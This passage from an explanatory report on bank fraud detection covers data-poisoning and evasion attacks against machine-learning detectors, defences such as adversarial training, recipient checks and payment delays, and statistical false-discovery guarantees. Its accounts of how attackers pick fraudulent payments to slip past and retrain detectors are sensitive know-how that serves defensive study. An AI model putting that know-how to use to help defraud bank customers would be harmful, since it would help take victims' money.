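Other ways of choosing the fraudulent payments can change the results even more. Romeo's *Improving poisoning attacks against banking fraud detection systems* (2022), a separate Milan thesis with the same title as Ventura's, reports an attack that steals up to 84 times as much as the existing method but is more likely to be detected.

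### Why cleaning the training data doesn't help

Banks could try to remove poisoned records before retraining. One common method looks for outliers, on the assumption that poisoned records differ from honest data. But the Milan attacker chooses times and amounts that fit the victim's habits. Every poisoned record has also passed the bank's own detector, which has already caught the most unusual attempts.

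Other methods look for labels that someone has tampered with, but here the bank itself labels the fraudulent payment as genuine because nobody flagged it. The label doesn't look out of place because the payment resembles the victim's real ones.

A third approach removes records that the model fits badly or that make it less accurate. According to Paladini and colleagues, this is poorly suited to attacks that make the detector worse only for a few victims. The attacker can also work so slowly that the bank needs months to collect enough poisoned records to see a drop in performance, and by then the money is gone.

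The researchers tested two kinds of outlier removal, and neither consistently reduced the losses. Their own countermeasure, which trains the detector on artificial frauds, worked better.

Newer research suggests that models outside banking have the same problem. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) studies models that predict a number instead of a category. Its attack balances damaging the model against keeping the poisoned records hard to detect, and it gets past existing defences.

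*Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports a different kind of attack, in which poisoning reduced an insurance-fraud model's recall from 88% to 47% and its accuracy from 97.2% to 74.5%. Missed frauds alone can't explain such a large drop in accuracy, so the poisoned model must also have flagged many honest claims. According to the survey *When AI Meets Wall Street*, the attack flipped 5% of the labels, which a customer making bank transfers can't do.

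Undetected fraud can get into training data by accident. *Feature-Context Consistency* (2026) tests a detector that learns from accounts assumed to be legitimate, using cryptocurrency data from XBlock and data from Reddit. With each available fraudulent account added once, making up 0.8% of the XBlock training data, the detector caught 85.6% of one type of camouflaged fraud, up from 80.5%. With fraudulent accounts repeated until they made up 10%, it caught only 39.0%. The share of legitimate accounts flagged also fell, from 4.6% to 2.7%. This may be partly because the same contamination affected the calibration set, which determines the threshold. On the Reddit data, detection hardly changed, and the other three types of attack remained easy to detect on both datasets.

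A detector can therefore tolerate some contamination, and 0.8% is far more than the 0.02% in the Milan study. However, these frauds were a general mixture, whereas the Milan attacker concentrates on particular customers' accounts.

### What a customer's report changes

The Milan study assumes that victims never complain, even if they lose thousands of euros in two months, so only the detector can protect them. A real customer might overlook a few small payments on a busy account but would probably notice losing €12,900. The largest losses in the study therefore depend most on this assumption.

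When a customer reports fraud, the thefts stop and the bank can correct its labels. In the invented example, suppose the customer reports all three frauds after the third round. The smallest known fraud is now €700 and the largest genuine payment is €400, so the next retraining puts the boundary at €550. This is lower than the original €800 because the poisoned records are now labelled as examples of the fraud that the detector was missing. The lower boundary also causes more false alarms, since the detector will now flag genuine payments between €550 and €800.

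Fraud reports take time, though. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) explains that in online shopping, reports are delayed because cardholders have to notice a payment and dispute it. *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) adds that some customers rarely read their statements.

The retraining schedule affects how much harm this delay does. If a customer takes ten days to report a fraud, a bank that retrains every week will always have trained on the wrong label at least once. A bank that retrains every two weeks will avoid this if the fraud happened in the first four days of the cycle. But the weekly bank can retrain on the corrected label sooner after the report arrives.

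Banks can also look for missed fraud themselves. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a second round of detection after a payment has gone through, in which investigators check the alerts and block the card if they confirm fraud. The paper proposes that this round also use the payments that follow a suspicious one. An attacker who returns every week with larger amounts would give such a system more evidence, but neither the Milan study nor Ventura's follow-up tests the attack against a bank that re-examines old payments.

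## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

Paladini and colleagues added artificial frauds to the training data. This greatly reduced the losses to the poisoning attack for five of the six detectors, but it also led the detectors to flag more genuine payments.

### Training on attacks before they happen

Researchers call this approach adversarial training. In its usual form, the training program attacks its own model. It alters a training example in a way that makes the model more likely to get it wrong, keeps the correct label, and then adjusts the model to do better on both versions:

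training error = α × error on the original + (1 − α) × error on the altered copy

where α sets the balance between the two. *Graph-Transformer Fraud Detection with Self-Supervised Pretraining and Conformal Risk Control* (2026) builds a similar term into a fraud detector, so that its scores stay stable when someone changes a payment's amount, time or description.

Like attacks borrowed from image recognition, the usual form of adversarial training alters the aggregated features directly, so the altered copies may not resemble anything an attacker could submit to a bank. Paladini and colleagues tried it on their neural network, using the fast gradient sign method to make the changes. Compared with no defence, the black-box attacker stole 13% more, the grey-box attacker 4% less and the white-box attacker 6% less. These differences could easily come from the random choice of victims.

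Their own version alters raw transactions instead. Each time the bank retrains its detector, it goes through these steps:

1. The bank trains a preliminary detector in the normal way, including any artificial frauds from earlier rounds.
2. It picks recent genuine payments at random and changes the recipient and the connection details, but keeps the amount and time. It then recomputes the aggregated features.
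3. It runs the altered payments through the preliminary detector and keeps only those that pass as genuine.
4. It replaces the original payments with these altered copies, labels them as fraud and trains the final detector.

In the paper's example, a customer sends €3,100 to an Italian account on an October evening and confirms the transfer by text message. The artificial fraud has the same amount and time, but the money goes to a Spanish account, the connection comes from a different internet provider, and there is no text message.

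The artificial frauds keep the amount and time, the two fields that the attacker controls, to teach the detector that an ordinary amount at an ordinary hour may still be fraud. A careful attacker will choose an amount and a time that are typical of the victim, so those fields can't reveal the fraud. The recipient can reveal it, because the money has to reach an account the attacker can use, and so can the connection if the attacker logs in from another device.

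The table shows how the defence changed the amount stolen, averaged over the attacker's three strategies, when the bank retrained its detector every two weeks.

| Detector | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box | Still stolen, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | −99% | −100% | −76% | €102,420 |
| Random forest | −93% | −83% | −70% | €89,213 |
| Support vector machine | −91% | −86% | −73% | €246,774 |
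| Logistic regression | −75% | −72% | −56% | €294,690 |
| Neural network | −57% | −65% | −35% | €326,453 |
| Combined system | −6% | −56% | −24% | €206,770 |

Without the defence, XGBoost lost more than three times as much to the black-box attacker as the random forest did, but with the defence it lost less than the random forest. The grey-box attacker also got nothing past the defended XGBoost with any strategy.

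Most of the benefit came from catching the first fraud against a customer, after which the bank froze the account. In the black-box attacks on XGBoost, the typical time to detection fell from about 11 days to less than three. The defence was less useful if it missed the first fraud. Against the support vector machine, the greedy black-box attacker stole 91% less in total with the defence in place, but the amount stolen grew by an average of 204% a week, compared with 105% without it.

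According to the paper's introduction, when the attacker had limited knowledge, the defence either stopped the attack completely or reduced the amount stolen by 31.89% to 95.55%. In the detailed results, however, the 31.89% is an increase. The combined system lost €46,622 to the conservative black-box attacker without the defence and €61,491 with it. The other five detectors all lost less to attackers with limited knowledge when defended, by 44.75% to 100%. Against an attacker with full knowledge, all six detectors lost less, by 18.12% to 84.26%.

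The researchers don't explain why the combined system benefited so little. Its autoencoder doesn't learn from fraud labels, so it may have learned nothing from the artificial frauds.

### The price of the artificial frauds

The defence increased false positives by between 13.37% and 82.72% in relative terms, depending on the detector. XGBoost flagged 5.03% of genuine payments before the defence, so an increase in this range would raise its rate to between 5.7% and 9.2%.

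Some extra false alarms are hard to avoid with this method. When a customer pays a holiday landlord for the first time over a hotel's internet connection, the payment looks much like one of the artificial frauds. The more artificial frauds the detector is trained on, the more likely it is to flag such a payment.

The results may also be somewhat optimistic. Paladini and colleagues chose the number of artificial frauds for each detector by testing it on frauds from their own white-box attacks, with the limit that false positives could at most double. A real bank wouldn't have examples of the attack it was about to face. The white-box attacker knew about the defence but still chose payments by the same rules as before. The researchers leave for future work any attacks designed to defeat the defence.

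The artificial frauds also cover only one type of theft, in which the attacker uses stolen login details on another device. Authorised fraud and malware that redirects a transfer from the customer's own device both leave the connection details unchanged, so only the recipient would stand out.

Finally, the bank needs to start with training data that contain no hidden attacks. Experts had inspected the researchers' data by hand, but few banks could do this for every transaction.

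### Why clipping fails and averaging is unreliable

FraudBench separately tests adversarial training, on public data and with a different attack. Zeng and colleagues compared adversarial training with two other defences. One clips extreme values before they reach the model, and the other replaces the neural network with the three-model ensemble. The table shows PR-AUC under the gradient attack with repair and mask, except on the 2013 card payments, where the attack had no constraints.

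| Dataset | No defence | Adversarial training | Clipping | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 card payments | 0.598 | 0.580 | 0.572 | 0.794 |
| IEEE-CIS | 0.412 | 0.453 | 0.367 | 0.030 |
| Lending Club | 0.105 | 0.316 | 0.105 | 0.108 |
| Sparkov | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.326 | 0.093 |

Adversarial training helped on three of the four datasets, most clearly on the loan dataset, where it tripled the score. On IEEE-CIS, the defended network scored 0.453 under attack, above the undefended network's 0.433 without an attack. At least part of that gain may reflect better detection of ordinary fraud, or chance, since scores varied by 0.02 to 0.03 between runs. The comparison covers only attacked records, so it doesn't show whether the defence increases false alarms in normal use.

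Clipping limits each number to within three standard deviations of its mean. If the mean payment is €80 and the standard deviation is €200, clipping reduces any amount above €680 to €680. The attack can change an amount by at most a tenth of a standard deviation, or €20. Clipping has no effect when the attack lowers a fraudulent payment from €300 to €280, because both amounts are within the limits. If the attack lowers a €900 payment to €880, clipping reduces both amounts to €680, which removes the attacker's change but also most of what made the payment look suspicious. This may explain why clipping made the scores worse on Sparkov and IEEE-CIS. Clipping would help against an attacker who submitted absurd values, but an attacker imitating a customer has no reason to submit them.

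The ensemble scored high on the 2013 card payments, but each test set had only about ten frauds, so the score is weak evidence that averaging protects a model. The ensemble probably just ranked the ordinary frauds better.

On IEEE-CIS and Sparkov, the ensemble did far worse than the neural network alone. Zeng and colleagues treat the ensemble as a different model and don't explain why it did worse. Averaging helps if an attack fools only one model slightly, but a large error in one score can still distort the average. For example, if the three models score a fraudulent payment 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, the average is 0.7. If the attack pushes the first score to zero, the average falls to 0.4, which may rank the fraud below thousands of genuine payments. The logistic regression or XGBoost may also have relied more than the neural network on fields the attacker controls.

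The attack also alters genuine payments, so a score of 0.030 shows that the ensemble is fragile but does not measure how many frauds a thief would get past it.

### A separate detector for manipulated histories

Fursov and colleagues also tried two defences for their sequence models, none of which was built to detect fraud.

The first defence was adversarial training, which adds manipulated sequences with correct labels to the training data. For most attacks, about 15,000 of these were enough to restore the model's accuracy on sequences of the same kind. The exception was the generative attack, which still worked, though less well.

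The second defence was a separate neural network that tries to tell manipulated sequences from real ones. Its accuracy depended on how the attacker made the change:

| Attack | Age, first dataset | Age, second dataset | Customer leaving | Loan default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, replaces past purchases | 50.0% | 62.3% | 66.1% | 42.2% |
| Generative, adds new purchases | 99.8% | 98.6% | 96.7% | 98.8% |
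| Gradient, replaces past purchases | 49.3% | 94.6% | 80.0% | 95.3% |
| Gradient, adds new purchases | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 100.0% |

The network recognised nearly all the sequences with purchases added at the end, including those from the generative attack. Half of the test sequences were manipulated, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The generative attack evades this defence only if it replaces past purchases, which someone who has taken over an account can't do.

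Even so, the network could raise many false alarms. If it makes both kinds of error equally often, its 98.6% accuracy means it would wrongly flag about 1.4% of unmanipulated sequences. That would be 14,000 out of a million customers, probably far more than the number of real attacks. An attacker who knew about the second network could also look for purchases that both models misclassify, which Fursov and colleagues didn't test.

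### Defences in working payment systems

Payment companies have published several defences since late 2025 and tested them mainly on real fraud attempts, which gives more realistic results than synthetic fraud. But nobody tested a defence against an attack designed to beat it, so we can't tell from the results how well the defences would work once attackers adapted.

*Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (He, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate way to create artificial frauds, developed for Ant International. Unlike FRAUD-RLA, which learns by trial and error, the method starts with real sequences of fraudulent payments and infers which choices the fraudsters seem to favour, such as switching cards after one is refused but keeping the same device. A program then generates new sequences that follow the same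 preferences, and the company adds them to the detector's training data.

In a 30-day live test on two detectors, the 2% of payments with the highest scores contained 43.9% of all frauds for one detector, up from 40.7%, and 44.6% for the other, up from 41.8%. The company caught 393 more fraudulent payments and prevented $9,738 in losses, about $25 for each additional fraud caught.

The gain depended heavily on the model. In tests on past data, the artificial sequences raised recall by 4.6 percentage points for a model that uses links between payments, but made almost no difference for XGBoost. For another sequence model, recall fell by 1.6 points. For the company's main detector, the new method raised recall by 1.6 points, but adding more copies of real frauds raised it by 1.1 points, so most of that gain didn't require artificial sequences.

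Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Patching the Blind Spots*, took a different approach at eBay and left the detector unchanged. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, read a summary of the detector's decision trees and of the features it gives too little weight. They then suggest rules for frauds it might miss. The researchers keep rules that match real fraud in recent data and calculate a lift for each, which is the fraud rate among high-scoring payments that match the rule divided by the rate among all high-scoring payments. If a payment matches one or more rules, the program adjusts its score:

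new odds = old odds × lift of the first matching rule × lift of the next, and so on

Here the odds are calculated from the payment's rank. A payment that scores higher than 95% of the others has odds of 19 to 1. A rule with a lift of 2 doubles the odds to 38 to 1, which is equivalent to scoring higher than 97.4% of the others. If a rule causes trouble, the company can remove it and restore the old score.

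The rules raised recall by 2.26 percentage points at the same precision. Continued training on recent data lowered recall by 7.69 points, even with careful tuning. Qu and colleagues attribute the drop to the training data, which contained only payments that earlier filters had approved. The change in recall ranged from −0.28 to +3.88 points depending on the language model, so the researchers averaged the output of three models. On a public set of bank-account data, recall hardly changed.

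Missed frauds can't shift an unchanged detector's decision boundary, which helps against poisoning, but they can distort the rules, since the lifts depend on the labels in recent data. The detector also can't adapt by itself when customers change their habits. In a replay of past data from one of eBay's older production models, rules set in one month improved precision over the next seven months by an average of 5.64 points at the same recall. eBay hasn't put the rules into live use.

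Amazon does use its defence. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a system that combines the scores of several detectors and updates the weight of each when new evidence shows whether an order was fraudulent. Fraudsters tend to probe for the threshold and then stay just below it, so the system learns most from orders near the threshold:

influence of an order = β × e^(−α × distance from the threshold)

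where α and β are settings that the company chooses. Losses fell visibly after Amazon introduced the system, but the paper doesn't say by how much.

This weighting could backfire under a poisoning attack, because it would give the most influence to frauds that only just passed as genuine. A bank would have to wait for reliable labels before using it.

At WeChat Pay, *Grad* (2025) tested a model that adds generated links to a network of users to expose disguised fraud. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random fraud above a random genuine case, was 93.3%, compared with 80.3% for the better of two existing models. This is a large improvement in ranking, but a bank would still need to know how many genuine payments the model flags at a practical threshold.

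### Controls outside the model

The mask that Zeng and colleagues used shows how much a bank can gain by relying on information that the attacker can't change. On IEEE-CIS, the gradient attack with repair alone reduced the neural network's PR-AUC from 0.433 to 0.079, but only to 0.412 when the mask was added. On Lending Club, the score under attack was 0.105 with or without the mask.

Which fields are safe depends on the type of fraud. A thief can't easily imitate the customer's device, but checking the device doesn't help against malware on it or against authorised fraud.

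Extra authentication stops a thief who has only the customer's password, but not one who talks the customer into confirming the payment. The EU's second Payment Services Directive generally requires customers to confirm electronic payments with two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a phone. For online payments, the confirmation must also be tied to the amount and recipient. In their 2025 report on payment fraud, the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank consider such authentication effective but warn that fraudsters are adapting.

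Authentication isn't always independent of the detector. EU rules let banks skip the second proof of identity for some online payments of up to €500 if their risk analysis rates the payment as low-risk. A fraudulent payment designed to get a low score could therefore avoid both the flag and the request for confirmation.

Banks can also check the recipient's name. Since 9 October 2025, the EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required euro-area banks to compare the name a customer enters with the name on the receiving account, and to warn the customer of a mismatch before they authorise the transfer. This can expose a criminal who claims to be the tax office but gives a private account number. It does little against a thief who controls the victim's account and can enter the correct name or ignore the warning. Honest customers may also see a warning if they enter a nickname or a company's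 trading name.

A delay gives the customer or an analyst time to notice fraud before the money leaves. Since October 2024, UK rules have let banks hold an outgoing domestic payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They don't let banks delay every first payment to a new recipient. If the grounds for suspicion come from the detector's score, a successful evasion attack also avoids the delay. In the euro area, an instant payment has to arrive within ten seconds, so the bank must decide almost immediately whether to send or refuse it.

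Delaying every first payment to a new recipient would be harder to evade, but it would mostly affect honest customers. Suppose 5% of the invented bank's million monthly payments go to new recipients. The bank would delay 50,000 payments a month, although there are only 1,000 frauds a month in total. Later payments to the same recipient would not be delayed, so the delay would have to last long enough for someone to discover the first fraud.

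The last of these controls limits what an attacker can learn from a refusal. He and colleagues describe a real case in which a fraudster quickly tried several cards for the same amount, then tried again with a lower amount. A rule for this pattern matched 3.95% of the payment sequences that ended in fraud and 0.25% of those that ended in a genuine payment. If the same shares applied to the invented bank, the rule would match about 40 frauds and 2,500 genuine payments. A match could justify an extra check, but blocking every match would mainly hurt honest customers.

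Hiding the reason for a refusal makes it harder for a person to work out what to change, but it doesn't affect FRAUD-RLA, which learns only from whether the bank accepts a payment. To slow such a program, the bank has to limit the number of attempts or delay its answer. The attacker uses a new card after each refusal, so a limit for each card isn't enough. The bank also needs to recognise attempts that share a device or follow the same pattern.

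### When is a false alarm worth it?

Butler and colleagues weigh the costs of reviews, false alarms and missed fraud to calculate the highest probability of fraud at which a company should still accept an order. For a bank transfer on which the bank earns nothing and could lose the full amount, their formula becomes

highest acceptable probability = (*c* + *f*) / (*v* + *f*)

where *v* is the amount, *c* is the cost of a review and *f* is the cost of troubling an honest customer. Suppose a review costs €5 and an unnecessary delay costs €20 in complaints and lost business. The bank should then accept a €100 payment unless the probability of fraud is above 21%. For the €1,400 transfer in the earlier example, the limit is 1.8%, and for a €5,000 transfer it is 0.5%.

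This is a better rule than a single threshold for all payments, but it needs scores that are true probabilities. An attacker could also respond by making smaller payments, which the bank would accept at higher scores, though the attacker would then take less with each one.

The same reasoning applies to a whole defence. In the study by Paladini and colleagues, the two months of the attack contained about 168,400 genuine payments. The researchers report the increase in false alarms only as a range for all detectors, so the table combines each detector's original false-alarm rate with both ends of that range. "Money saved" is the average reduction in black-box losses. The last column shows how much each extra false alarm could cost before the defence cost more than it saved.

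| Detector | Money saved | Extra false alarms | Break-even cost per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | €265,808 | 990 to 6,100 | €44 to €270 |
| Logistic regression | €193,505 | 1,100 to 6,780 | €29 to €176 |
| XGBoost | €185,342 | 1,130 to 7,010 | €26 to €164 |
| Neural network | €152,972 | 1,040 to 6,420 | €24 to €147 |
| Random forest | €50,877 | 1,640 to 10,130 | €5 to €31 |
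| Combined system | €3,353 | 2,110 to 13,040 | €0.26 to €1.59 |

At €25 per false alarm, the defence would pay for itself with XGBoost, the logistic regression and the support vector machine, even with the largest increase in false alarms. With the random forest, it would pay for itself only if false alarms rose by less than about 17%, because the forest lost little without the defence and already raised many false alarms. The combined system would lose money in every case.

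These figures assume an attack on thirty customers every two months. If such an attack happened only once a year, the bank would still have the extra false alarms all year, and the break-even cost for XGBoost would fall to between €4 and €27.

Many banks have a fixed number of analysts, so they couldn't review the extra payments. They would have to raise the threshold after adding the defence, and would then miss some of the frauds it had learned to catch. The live test at Ant International is a more useful guide for these banks, because the company measured the gain without flagging a larger share of payments. Each extra fraud in the top 2% replaced a genuine payment, so false alarms fell slightly as detection improved.

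## What do statistical error guarantees promise a bank?

A bank that flags 1% of its payments knows how many its analysts will review, but not how many of those will be genuine. At the hypothetical bank with a million payments a month, 92% of the flagged payments were genuine. If the bank wants at most 10% of its flagged payments to be genuine on average, some statistical methods guarantee this for any detector, as long as the genuine payments meet one condition.

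Let *R* be the number of payments that the bank flags in a batch and *V* the number of those that are genuine. The false discovery rate (FDR) is the expected share of genuine payments among the flagged ones:

FDR = E[*V* / max(*R*, 1)]

E stands for the average over many repetitions. The max avoids division by zero, so the share counts as zero when the bank flags nothing. If the batch contains *m*₁ frauds and the bank flags *D* of them, the power is

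power = E[*D* / *m*₁]

Power is the expected value of recall, and the FDR is the expected value of one minus precision. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach, 2026) describes the FDR in practical terms as the share of investigation effort that is wasted.

### From a score to a p-value

The score of an anomaly detector has no fixed meaning, since 0.7 may be rare for one model and common for another. A conformal p-value replaces the score with its rank among the scores of known genuine payments. The bank computes it in four steps:

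1. It splits a collection of genuine payments into two parts and trains the detector on the first.
2. It uses the detector to score the second part, called the calibration set.
3. It scores each new payment with the same detector.
4. It counts the calibration scores that are at least as high as the new score, and computes

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

where *n* is the size of the calibration set. Suppose the set contains 19 payments and two of them score at least as high as a new transfer. The transfer's p-value is (1 + 2) / 20 = 0.15. A payment that scores above the whole calibration set gets 1/20 = 0.05, the smallest value possible here.

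These p-values are reliable if the calibration payments and the new genuine ones are exchangeable, meaning that if they were shuffled together, nobody could tell from the payments themselves that the order had changed. A new genuine payment is then equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so it has a one in 20 chance of coming first and getting a p-value of 0.05. In general, the chance that a genuine payment gets a p-value of *t* or less is at most *t*.

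This argument holds however the detector works. Even a detector with random scores would produce valid p-values, but it would be useless, because frauds would get the same spread of p-values as genuine payments. The bank does have to keep the calibration set out of the training data. Otherwise the detector would already have learned those payments as normal and would score them lower than new genuine payments, making the new ones look more unusual than they are.

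### Choosing how many payments to flag

A p-value limits the risk of a false alarm for one payment at a time. If the invented bank flagged every payment with a p-value of 0.05 or less, it could expect up to 49,950 false alarms a month, compared with only 1,000 frauds. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure (BH) sets a threshold for the whole batch instead. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest *k* for which

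*k*-th smallest p-value ≤ α × *k* / *m*

where α is the target FDR. The bank then flags the *k* payments with the smallest p-values.

If the bank flags every payment with a p-value up to *t*, it should expect to flag at most *m* × *t* genuine payments. If it flags *k* payments in total, the estimated share of false discoveries is *m* × *t* / *k*. BH flags as many payments as it can while keeping this estimate at or below α.

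This reasoning isn't yet a proof, because the bank uses the same p-values to choose the threshold, and the p-values depend on one another. If the calibration set happens to contain few high scores, all the new payments get smaller p-values. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) proved that, roughly, a larger p-value for one genuine payment never makes larger p-values for the others less likely. An earlier theorem by Benjamini and Yekutieli shows that under this kind of dependence, BH keeps the FDR to at most α times the share of genuine payments in the batch.

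### Twelve frauds among a thousand payments

Suppose the bank has 1,000 calibration payments and 1,000 new ones, and sets a target of 10%. The smallest possible p-value is 1/1001, or about 0.000999. BH flags *k* payments only if the *k*-th smallest p-value is at most 0.0001*k*. The table shows what happens when several payments tie at the minimum and the rest have much larger p-values.

| Payments tied at the minimum | Their p-value | BH limit | Result |
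|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.000999 | 0.0005 | None flagged |
| 9 | 0.000999 | 0.0009 | None flagged |
| 10 | 0.000999 | 0.0010 | All flagged |
| 12 | 0.000999 | 0.0012 | All flagged |

BH flags payments at the minimum p-value only if at least ten tie there or enough others have p-values close to it. For example, twenty payments at the two lowest possible p-values would be enough. If the batch contains twelve frauds that all score above the whole calibration set, BH flags all twelve. On average, about one of the 988 genuine payments will also reach the minimum and become a false alarm.

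With only five such frauds, the bank would almost always miss them all. Hennhöfer and Preisach (2026) calculate in *Beyond Validity* that power can't exceed 3.1% in this case, however good the detector is. BH can flag the five frauds only if at least five genuine payments also have very small p-values, in which case at least half of the flagged payments would be false alarms.

A larger calibration set solves this problem by allowing smaller p-values. For a perfect detector to find the frauds without help from genuine payments, the bank needs

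*n* + 1 ≥ 1 / (α × share of frauds in the batch)

With a target of 10% and one fraud in 1,000 payments, a bank needs about 10,000 calibration payments. At the fraud rates that Open Banking and the Central Bank of Ireland report, it needs about 25,000 and 100,000 respectively. A large bank has enough payments, but it must also be sure they are genuine.

Real detectors aren't perfect, and they need a very low false alarm rate when fraud is rare. To catch half of its 1,000 monthly frauds at a false discovery share of 10%, the invented bank could raise only about 55 false alarms among 999,000 genuine payments, or one in 18,000. Common measures of ranking don't always show whether a detector is that precise. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated two detectors with the same AUC of 0.9, in batches where 5% of the cases were anomalies. One had a power of 49.5% and the other 0.02%, because only the first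 often placed anomalies at the very top of the ranking.

### Learning from genuine payments only

Bates and colleagues propose a scheme that follows the steps above, with a detector such as an isolation forest that learns only from genuine payments. The guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets the bank might have drawn, but a bank usually keeps the same set for some time. If that set contains too few unusual payments, the bank will raise too many false alarms in every batch.

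Bates and colleagues also offer a stronger version for banks that use one fixed calibration set. It raises the small p-values enough that they are valid for that particular set with, say, 90% confidence. With 1,000 calibration payments, the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046. BH then requires 46 payments with the smallest possible p-value instead of ten, so the twelve frauds in the example would no longer be enough to trigger a flag.

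The researchers tested both versions on the 2013 European card payments, with a target FDR of 20% and a variant of BH that estimates the share of genuine payments. The ordinary version had an average FDR of 19.1% and a power of 67.9%, but its FDR was 22.8% or more for the worst tenth of training and calibration sets. The stronger version lowered that 22.8% to 20.2% and the average FDR to 16.2%, while reducing power only to 61.1%.

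The stronger guarantee reduced power only slightly here because one in ten test payments was fraudulent, nearly sixty times the share in the full dataset. In a simulation by Hennhöfer and Preisach with 5% anomalies and 1,000 calibration cases, the stronger guarantee reduced power from 55.7% to 0.1%. With 5,000 calibration cases, power fell only from 60.8% to 48.1%. A bank that wants the stronger guarantee should therefore first collect a much larger calibration set.

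### Learning from the new batch as well

An anomaly detector trained only on genuine payments can't learn which kinds of unusual payment are likely to be fraud. Marandon, Lei and colleagues (2022) address this in *Adaptive novelty detection with false discovery rate guarantee* with AdaDetect, a method that also learns from the new, unlabelled batch of payments.

AdaDetect splits the genuine payments into two parts and mixes the second part with the new batch. It then trains a classifier, such as a random forest, to distinguish the first part from the mixture. Most payments in the mixture are genuine and look like those in the first part. Frauds occur only in the mixture, so a good classifier learns to give high scores to payments that resemble fraud. The bank then uses the second part as the calibration set, computes p-values and applies BH as before.

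Unlike the scheme by Bates and colleagues, this one also trains on the calibration payments. The guarantee still holds because the training program treats every payment in the mixture alike and has no information about which ones are new. A new genuine payment therefore remains exchangeable with the calibration payments.

Marandon and colleagues compared the two schemes on the same card data, with a target of 10%. They used 5,000 genuine payments for training and calibration, and each test batch contained 900 genuine payments and 100 frauds. The one-class support vector machine in the table learns a boundary around the genuine payments.

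| Scheme | Model | FDR | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bates and colleagues | One-class support vector machine | 0% | 0% |
| Bates and colleagues | Isolation forest | 9% | 39% |
| AdaDetect | Support vector machine | 7% | 68% |
| AdaDetect | Neural network | 9% | 80% |
| AdaDetect | Random forest | 9% | 85% |

All five combinations kept the FDR below the target, but their power ranged from 0% to 85%. AdaDetect's advantage would probably shrink at realistic fraud rates, because a batch of 1,000 payments would contain about one fraud, which gives the classifier almost nothing to learn from. A bank could use much larger batches, but they would take longer to fill.

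Both schemes split the genuine payments at random, so two runs on the same data can flag different customers. *Full conformal novelty detection* (Lee, Popov and Ren, 2026) avoids the split and uses all the reference data for both training and calibration. It replaces p-values with e-values, which are never negative and average at most 1 for a genuine payment. A large e-value is evidence of fraud, and a version of BH for e-values decides which payments to flag. The gain is largest when reference data are scarce, which is less of a problem in bank fraud detection than in the paper's own application, detecting malicious prompts to language models.

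### What "on average" allows

The FDR is an average over batches, so a single batch can be much worse. In the twelve-fraud example, there is about a one in four chance that two or more genuine payments also reach the minimum. At least 14% of the flags (two of 14) would then be false alarms, even though the average over all batches stays below 10%. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (Song, Jin and Candès, 2026) provides a bound for the batch at hand, so a bank can say with, for example, 90% confidence that no more than a certain share of that batch's flags are false.

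Their bound holds for every possible threshold at once, so the bank can look at the results before choosing one. With BH, the bank has to fix its target false discovery rate in advance. A manager who sees very few flags at 5% and then switches to 10% loses BH's guarantee.

The share of false alarms can also vary within a batch, which the average doesn't show. Suppose the bank flags 100 payments and ten are legitimate. The 80 most suspicious might include only one false alarm, and the other 20 might include nine. Only 10% of the flags would be wrong overall, but the bank would be wrong about almost half of the customers near the threshold. Gao, Roquain and Xiang (2026), in *Conformal novelty detection with false discovery rate control at the boundary*, developed procedures that limit the error rate at the threshold. They also found that an existing correction for the problem can fail with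 conformal p-values.

### Missed fraud and individual customers

An FDR guarantee places no limit on missed fraud, since a bank that never flags anything has an FDR of zero. A strict target can even increase missed fraud. If the invented bank caught all 1,000 frauds and 10% of its flags were false, it would flag only about 1,100 payments, although its analysts have time for 10,000. With its actual detector, 75% of the flags are false even when the bank flags only 2,000 payments. To reach 10%, it would have to flag far fewer, and it would miss most of the fraud.

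That may be a poor tradeoff for large transfers. In the earlier example of Amazon's cost rule, the bank stops a €1,400 transfer if the probability of fraud is above 1.8%, so it accepts many false alarms to prevent one large loss. An FDR target gives every false alarm the same weight and ignores the amount at risk.

The guarantee also doesn't give the probability that a particular payment is fraudulent. A p-value of 0.001 doesn't mean there is a 0.1% chance that the payment is genuine. At the invented bank, about 999 genuine payments a month would have a p-value that small. Even if all 1,000 frauds did too, about half of these payments would be genuine.

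Whether BH flags her payment also depends on other people's payments. Hennhöfer and Preisach simulated one anomaly in batches of different sizes, keeping its p-value the same. BH flagged it 74.5% of the time in a batch of 25, but only 44.7% of the time in a batch of 250. When nine other anomalies replaced normal cases in the larger batch, the figure rose to 69.9%. A burst of crude frauds therefore makes the BH threshold less strict, which is the opposite of its effect under the 1% rule. The bank becomes more likely to flag a subtler fraud, but also more likely to flag genuine payments.

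False alarms may also fall mainly on certain groups. A business that regularly pays suppliers abroad may look unusual compared with the whole customer base, so the bank could flag it repeatedly without exceeding the overall target. The bank could also miss unusual transactions because, as Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization*, a transaction can be common in general but highly unusual for a particular group of users. When calculating p-values, they give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one. This makes the comparison fairer but leaves fewer relevant cases, so they also use data from the new batch to partly make up for this.

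BH can't screen instant payments because it has to be applied to a whole batch at once. Some versions handle payments one at a time, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that these are more cautious in practice because they can't use later p-values. BH is better suited to choosing which of the day's completed payments analysts should review.

### When genuine behaviour changes

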